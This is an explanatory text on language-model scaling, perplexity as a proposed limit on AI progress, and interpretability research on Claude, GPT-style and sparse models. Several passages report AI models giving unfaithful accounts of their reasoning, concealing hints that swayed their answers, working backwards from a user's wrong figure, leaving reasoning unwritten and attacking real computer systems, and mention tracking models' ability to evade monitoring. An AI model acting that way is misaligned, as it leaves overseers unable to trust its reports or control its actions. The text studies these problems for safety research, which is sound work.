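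The results were mostly poor. GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English, about a third of the score Google's translation network reached on similar tests. The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, since they had tried to remove non-English pages and later found only about 10 megabytes of French in the training text.

GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) focused on in-context learning, in which the user includes examples of a task in the model's input. If the input is "cheese = fromage, house = maison, bread =", the most likely next word is "pain". The examples change the model's activations but not its parameters, so they don't affect later texts. On the French-to-English translation test, GPT-3 scored 21.2 BLEU without examples and 39.2 with them.

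GPT-3 could also do some arithmetic, which the next smaller version mostly could not:

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half right | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.4% |
| Five-digit addition | under 10% | 9.3% |

To check for memorised answers, the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3 also sometimes failed to carry a one, which suggests it was using a procedure that partly worked. This evidence is indirect, like the evidence McCoy and colleagues had to collect for BERT, because nobody could inspect the procedure directly.

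Exam scores followed the same trend. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI lists scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Scores then levelled off, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

A model trained only to predict text is awkward to use because it may follow a question with more questions, as a web page might. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. An output may be rewarded because a person approves of it or because it solves a problem correctly. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the first stage,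 pretraining, gives a model its knowledge, and later training lets the model access it.

### Scaling laws

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a larger GPT-2 would predict better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers of different sizes and found that the loss, meaning the average prediction error, followed a simple formula. For a model with N parameters and enough training text:

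loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The loss here uses natural logarithms, so the perplexity is e raised to the loss. Starting from GPT-2's size, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 6.9 |
| 150 billion | 1.62 | 5.1 |

Each tenfold increase in model size cuts the loss by 16%, so halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large.

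In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their formula also includes D, the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text is, which no model can get below. The other terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The formula implied that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. The researchers tested this with Chinchilla, which took about as much computation to train as DeepMind's earlier Gopher:

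| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.936 |

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and did better on most tests. Researchers also improved training methods, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that increases in computing power contributed even more to the gains of this period.

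### OpenAI's figures for 2022 to 2026

Pachocki's post of November 2026 gave outsiders a rare look at how much prediction had improved. OpenAI had measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of their training text. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on the German news site KIberblick, lists the main figures and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them.

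OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which Raschka explains uses natural logarithms, so perplexity is again e raised to the reported figure. For GPT-3.5, e^0.99 is 2.69. Dividing the log-perplexity by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives the same error in bits.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per token | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | Fluent conversation |
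| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | below 1.15 | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

The differences look small because they are averages per token. The gap of 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the newest model in the table adds up to 23 over 100 tokens. A typical stretch of that length is therefore e²³, or about 10 billion, times as probable under the newer model. These figures can't be compared with the perplexity of 109 for Jurafsky and Martin's trigram model, because that model predicted whole words of newspaper text instead of pieces of code.

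Progress has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Scaling laws alone would predict a gradual slowdown.

The cause of the steep stretch is less certain. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once, so the rise would partly be catching up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits that account. It also notes that the code sample is small and that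 OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way, which can shift the scores.

### Kaplan's objections to the yardstick

Pachocki wants AI companies to use perplexity, with other measurements, to set common limits on their models' performance. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, something close to interpretability, had reached an agreed milestone.

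Jared Kaplan, who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it ignores reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

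Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be very capable, but it gives every text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on those texts is infinite, like that of an unsmoothed trigram model on text with an unseen trigram.

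Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains a model on thousands of practice tasks, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

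Ivanov estimated how much perplexity misses, using 19 models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year on a general index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public models. If the past is a guide, about half of the progress would continue under a fixed limit on perplexity. Companies facing a real limit would probably put more effort into gains that don't require lower perplexity. The study also weakens the criticism that OpenAI's figures reflect only a growing focus on code, because perplexity on code and on web text gave nearly the same result.

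### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code before the model was finished. According to its 2023 technical report, it did this by fitting a scaling law to smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Abilities were harder to predict. OpenAI also correctly forecast GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems, but the report describes a reasoning task on which models had become worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

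Some sudden jumps come from the way researchers score a test. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p⁵:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
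| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

Steady improvement on individual digits looks like a sudden jump if the test counts only fully correct answers. A forecaster who measures accuracy on individual digits could see the ability coming, but has to know beforehand which ability to measure. According to KIberblick, Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

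An average over all tokens also doesn't show where a model improved. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a set of tests that measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, because a model that scores well on one kind may not score well on another. Even with these separate scores, researchers still have to test the model to find out whether lower perplexity comes with a new ability.

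The network is no easier to inspect. Google's translation network at least had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. GPT-3 has 96 layers of almost the same design, none of them built specifically for translation, arithmetic or grammar, so an engineer who finds a wrong sum has no arithmetic component to check. Processing each token takes about 350 billion arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. A person doing one operation per second would need about 11,000 years to retrace a single token, and would still not know what algorithm the network had used.

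OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4, so most outside researchers can study these models only through their outputs.

### Prediction and explanation in linguistics

Chomsky's complaint about "approximating unanalyzed data" applies to these models more than to any earlier system. In a 2012 interview with *The Atlantic*, he imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that analyses endless video of what happens outside a window. The computer might predict what happens next better than physicists can, but he would not call that physics. Physicists look for principles, often through experiments that exclude most of what the video would show.

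Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, had already answered the complaint in his 2011 essay. He argued that science needs accurate description as well as theory, and that Chomsky's theories get some of the facts wrong. One theory treats subject-dropping as a switch that is on in Spanish and off in English. But English speakers often drop subjects too, as in "Seems fine to me". Describing this takes a probability rather than a switch. Norvig accepted that nobody can understand a model by reading billions of parameters one at a time, but thought people can learn from where it succeeds and fails and how much data it needs.

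Steven Piantadosi went further in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). Chomsky had argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without innate principles. Piantadosi replied that large models learn grammar from text alone, with no such principles built in. He also regards the models as theories of language because they make precise predictions about any sentence, which no hand-written grammar does.

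GPT-3 doesn't show what a child could learn without innate help, because it needed far more text than a child hears. It trained on about 300 billion tokens, while a child may hear around 100 million words by the age of thirteen, about three thousand times fewer. GPT-3 does refute the stronger claim that prediction can't teach grammar at all, as did the agreement tests on much smaller networks.

### Impossible languages

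In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull objected that such models can learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as they learn human ones. Linguists believe, for example, that no human language has a rule that puts one word a fixed number of words from another. If a model learns such a rule as easily as it learns English, its success with English can't explain why human languages have the form they do.

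Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered a 100-million-word collection of English to create artificial languages and trained small GPT-2 models on each from scratch. For some languages, they shuffled the words of every sentence. For others, they moved a marker for the verb's number four words to the right, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

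The models generally learned the altered languages less well than unaltered ones. Random shuffling was the hardest, but it is weak evidence because it adds randomness that no learner could predict. Fixed shuffling is a better test because it rearranges all sentences of a given length in the same reversible way, so every original sentence corresponds to exactly one shuffled sentence. By the chain rule, a perfect predictor would then have the same perplexity on both versions. GPT-2 did worse on the shuffled version, so the difficulty came from the way it learns. With the moving marker, the differences were much smaller, and the models still learned the counting rule fairly well.

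The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the experiment never compared a counting rule with a rule based on phrases, the kind linguists consider natural. In the unaltered language the marker stayed next to the verb, so GPT-2 may just prefer short distances. In 2025, Imry Ziv and colleagues extended the tests to more languages and found that GPT-2 learned most of them and their impossible versions equally easily. The claim that models learn everything equally easily is therefore false, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they share the limits of human learners.

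### An unreadable model as a theory

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both worked on the 2024 experiments, take a middle position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They argue that linguists can use language models as model systems, much as biologists use fruit flies, but that the models don't replace theories of linguistic structure. They also see the models as proof that a learner can acquire much of language through gradual statistical learning.

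Whether a model could itself be a theory depends on what the theory consists of. The trained weights predict well but give a linguist little to understand, since nobody can state the algorithm in them. The training procedure is a better candidate because it can be described in a few pages, people understand it, and experiments can test whether a given kind of network, trained on a given kind of text, will acquire a given piece of grammar.

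Kanishka Misra and Mahowald tested such a claim in 2024 with the unusual phrase "a beautiful five days", which combines "a" with a plural noun. They removed every phrase of this type from a training text of about 100 million words and trained new models on the rest. The models still preferred the phrase to scrambled versions such as "beautiful a five days". When the researchers also removed related phrases, such as "a few days", the preference weakened. The models evidently learned the rare pattern partly from common ones that resemble it.

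Linguists can't run this experiment on children because they can't control every sentence a child hears. The result gives them a specific explanation to test in people by other means. Misra and Mahowald reached that explanation without examining any model weights.

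## Claude, attempts to read a trained model

Anthropic's researchers can inspect every weight and record every activation in Claude, the company's family of language models, but they can't simply look up why Claude gave a particular answer. Anthropic has mostly built tools for reading models after training, while OpenAI has tried to train networks that are readable from the start. By 2025, Anthropic's tools could sometimes recover the intermediate steps behind a single output.

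### More features than dimensions

An obvious way to read a network is to look at the texts that most activate each neuron, or unit. In early language models the results were often confusing, because the same neuron responded to several things that seemed unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "plural" or "French text". The number of dimensions is how many numbers an activation contains. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic developed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

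Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the network has to record three features. The network can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0) for "plural", (−0.5, 0.87) for "French" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "legal". It records a text by adding the directions of the features present. A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero.

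| Features present | Activation | "Plural" reading | "French" reading | "Legal" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| plural, French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three features fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one is present at a time. With two present, each reading falls by half, and with all three, they cancel out and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works well only if most features are rare. Elhage and colleagues saw this in small networks they trained. When features were common, a network with two dimensions stored two and dropped the rest, but when features were rare, it stored five, with directions that formed a pentagon. Larger networks can store far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with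 the number of dimensions.

In the example, the first number is 1 for plurals and −0.5 for both French and legal text, so someone who inspects only that number finds a mixture with no natural name. Rotating the vectors can make the columns of word vectors easier to interpret, but it doesn't solve this problem because two columns can't line up with three features.

The weights can mislead an inspector for the same reason. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study on Anthropic's research site, examines a one-layer transformer in which 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions. The model can complete the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where "E" has to follow "IN". But on the direct path from "IN" to the output, the largest weight favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight can only make predictions worse. Training could not adjust each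 connection separately because they all pass through the same 256 dimensions. The model still completes the word because other paths outweigh this one. An inspector who started with the largest weights would mistake this one for something the model had learned.

Writing out every such connection separately expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million. The researchers could delete the least effective 70% of these and raise the loss by only 0.01, but the connections that helped the model still outnumbered its original parameters.

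### Dictionaries of features

If activations are sums of feature directions, a program might recover the directions from a large number of examples. This is the purpose of the sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Solinsky and Pakhomov found features for the plural. It is a small network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation it reads. For an activation h, it computes:

f = max(0, Wh + b)

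ĥ = Df + c

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction. W and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training reduces:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activation, and the second is a penalty for using features. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could describe one activation in many ways. In the two-dimensional example, (2, 0) equals 2 × plural and also 3 × plural + 1 × French + 1 × legal. Both have zero error, but if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses fewer features.

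The dictionary comes without labels, so a person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and names it. The name may be wrong or too narrow. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affected the output.

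### From features to a graph

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. In 2025 Anthropic published two companion papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, about attribution graphs, which trace the steps from a prompt to one output token. The researchers build a graph as follows:

1. They train a substitute for the small networks inside the model's layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features have to reproduce what those networks produce, not what they receive. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the substitute had 30 million features.
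2. They run a prompt and record the active features. Whatever the features fail to reproduce, they add back as an error term, so the substitute gives exactly the original result on this prompt.
3. They fix the attention weights at their values from that run. The effect of one feature on another is then a simple product. A feature with strength 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2 to the next feature's input.
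4. They remove features and connections that contribute little to the output, and group similar features by hand.
5. They suppress or strengthen features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the substitute. Claude might reach the same token by another route.

### A fact in two steps

Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who wrote the second of the 2025 papers, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A model could get this right by recalling that Dallas and Austin often occur together, or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. The simplified graph contained the second route:

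```
"Dallas" ───→ Texas ───────────┐
                               ├──→ say "Austin"
"capital" ──→ say a capital ───┘
```

To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features from prompts about other places. With California's features the model answered "Sacramento", and with the Byzantine Empire's it answered "Constantinople". The model therefore did use Texas as an intermediate step, as the graph indicated. But the graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both explanations were partly right.

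Unlike the tests that exposed BERT's shortcuts, this one let the researchers look for the intermediate step itself and then change it.

### An addition and the model's account of it

Claude 3.5 Haiku also answered "36+59=" correctly, with "95". GPT-3's mistakes had given only indirect hints of how it added. In Claude, Lindsey and colleagues found two paths running side by side:

| Path | Input | Result |
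|---|---|---|
| Rough size | a number near 36 plus a number near 60 | about 92 |
| Last digit | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | ends in 5 |

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The reply correctly describes how schools teach addition, but the network used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and separately learned to do them by whatever method reduced its prediction error. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation is plausible but not faithful, and no reader could have discovered this from the text.

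Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they had found just a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic estimated at the time that a graph took a few hours to understand, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Because the method fixes the attention weights, it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

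### Written reasoning in place of a trace

Claude described its addition after giving the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and this text is the closest thing they have to the chain of goals that SHRDLU stored. It has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards because it can be part of the computation. Every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so if it writes "6 + 9 = 15", later steps can use the 15.

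A model's written reasoning need not be what determines its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer from that point. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should often change. It did on algebra problems, but hardly ever on easy science questions, which the model could evidently answer without the written reasoning.

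Reasoning that does affect the answer can still leave out the answer's main cause. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

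The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes a case where the model wrote its steps in the opposite order to its computation. A user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, adding that working it out by hand had given 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that multiplying by five gave 4. According to the attribution graph, it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to get 0.8. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.

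Unlike SHRDLU's stored goals, a language model's written steps are predictions, just as its answer is, and the design doesn't guarantee that they show what produced the answer. The steps are often useful, and a model may need them for long problems, but someone has to test how far they can be trusted on each kind of task.

### Turning activations into text

Researchers who want to know what a model has left unwritten have to go back to the activations, and both feature dictionaries and graphs take skill to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May, describe a method whose results are in ordinary English. It uses two language models:

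- The activation verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it, of up to about 500 tokens.
- The activation reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. The training signal is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained:

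share explained = 1 − average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation

If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the share of variance explained is 0.7. A reconstructor that always produced the mean would score 0. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This signal rewards any description the reconstructor can decode, even if it is false or written in a private code. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries that another Claude model had written, then penalized large departures from that starting point. They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, changing the order of their points or translating them into French. These changes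 made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The remaining danger is that the verbalizer, being a language model, can invent plausible details. Given an activation from a text on Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad claims about a text's subject were right more often than specific ones, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Further training did not make false claims rarer.

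Readers can check claims of this sort against the text, but they can't do that for claims about what the model is planning, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that point. When this addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the poems were odd, but it shows that the description had identified something that affected the output.

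In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and altered its calculating tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed the tool's result.

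The method has also helped to find faults in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to a Russian speaker even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Unlike an entry in Candide's tables, the descriptions only suggested a cause, and the researchers had to search the data to confirm it.

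Describing every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Each description also covers only what one activation contains, not how the model computed it. For example, a description can show that "rabbit" was present at the end of a line, but not how the model finds rhymes.

### A dispute about single neurons

Superposition is still a hypothesis, and in the autumn of 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to establish it, argued that it was mostly wrong. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, re-examines InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. This network had supplied the best-known polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in its later layers to faults in the network's design. When he used newer design features but kept the size and training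 data the same, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two poles separately. From preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

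Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to how neurons develop during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. But as this example shows, the percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata accepts this, and also that they change with how many weak activations one includes.

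Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire with Cammarata among its authors, made more exact measurements on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations | Loss rises by 2.9% |
| Use a neuron's written description to predict whether it fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% correct |
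| Delete a neuron, then replace its strong activations with values guessed from the description | Recovers 73% of the recoverable damage |

The first result means most of a neuron's effect comes from the few occasions when it is very active, so an inspector has much less to explain. A rise of 2.9% is small but not negligible. It is roughly what the 2020 scaling law predicts for a model with a third fewer parameters. The second test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. The third is harder, and more than a quarter of the recoverable damage remained. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

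Other researchers had already expressed doubts about Cammarata's essay in an October article in *MIT Technology Review*, which the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall outlook.

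The November measurements partly answer Potts, since they come from tests that others can repeat. They don't answer Hilton, because Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a recognisable job, while Hilton estimates how much of the model's working anyone can explain. A person could label every neuron involved in adding 36 and 59 and still not see that the model combines a rough total with a last digit. XCON's readable rules posed a similar problem. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

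If he is right, researchers could study a model's own parts without first training a second network to untangle them. Superposition would still better explain some models, such as the one-layer transformer whose largest weight from "IN" was useless. But that model is tiny and may not resemble larger ones.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how they work together. Lindsey (December 3, 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies models at levels of detail other than their smallest parts.

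One reason to study a model's internals is that people need explanations of misbehaviour now. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know which part of the situation led a model to act as it did. Laboratories also report that models leave more of their reasoning unwritten as they improve, so the written text is a less complete record and the need to read activations grows. Lindsey also wants to predict the effects of training. Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and understanding its internals better might explain why.

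Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal and chose problems where it could measure progress by experiment.

Investigating one incident takes much less than a complete account of the network. Researchers found the faulty Russian examples using rough descriptions and a search of the training data, without working out how Claude chooses a language. But explaining individual incidents can't certify that a model will never behave in some way, because the next failure may come from a part of the model that nobody has examined.

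## OpenAI's sparse transformers, a measured price for readability

Anthropic's tools start from a finished model, whereas a group at OpenAI changed the training so that the finished network would have far fewer connections to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a range of small models this way and measured how well each one predicts text and how large its circuits are. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together perform one task. They could then plot how much prediction worsens as circuits become smaller and easier to read.

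### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, which researchers call dense, almost every weight is nonzero and each neuron connects to thousands of others, which leaves plenty of room for superposition. Gao and colleagues limited the connections by adding a step to the usual procedure:

1. The training program adjusts the weights by gradient descent.
2. In each table of weights, it keeps the largest values, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a tiny table contains 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −0.7 and half may stay, it becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7.
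3. It repeats both steps, lowering the share of weights that may stay over the first half of training.

In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models have roughly the design of GPT-2 and were trained on Python code that other OpenAI models generated. Some of this code was deliberately simple and repetitive, so that even small models might learn recognisable circuits.

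Gao and colleagues measured capability by the model's loss on this kind of code. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to continue a variable's name differently depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a program searches for the smallest part of the network that can still perform it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The program switches off as many neurons and channels as it can, freezing each at its average value. The score is the number of connections left, averaged over the tasks. The same search works on dense models, so they can be compared with sparse ones.

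### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a single or double quote must close with the same kind. The circuit for choosing the closing quote works in two steps. It has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 edges (the nonzero weights between them).

First, an early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is a quote detector, which is positive on either kind of opening quote. The other gives the type of quote, positive for double and negative for single. Then an attention head uses the detector to find the quote and copies its type to the end of the text. With invented numbers for a string that opens with a single quote, the arithmetic looks like this:

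| Token | Quote detector | Attention weight | Quote type |
|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| opening single quote | 4 | 0.95 | −1 |
| hello | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| world | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Applying softmax to the detector's values gives the weights. The head outputs 0.95 × −1 = −0.95, and the model predicts a single quote because this output is negative.

The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues switched off everything outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they switched off only the circuit. An inspector can therefore state the algorithm the model uses for this task, an ability Creel calls functional transparency, and can also point to the weights that carry it out. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes, but there are few enough for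 a person to check.

The group worked out three circuits by hand, including this one. They chose tasks that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

### An error foreseen from the circuit

A second circuit determines how many square brackets should close a Python list. A flat list needs one, and a list inside another list may need two. One attention head gives every opening bracket a positive value and averages this value over all the tokens so far. A second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

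An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.075:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | one bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the complete model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also got the model to treat a flat list as nested by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Dense models of similar ability made the same kind of mistake on long lists.

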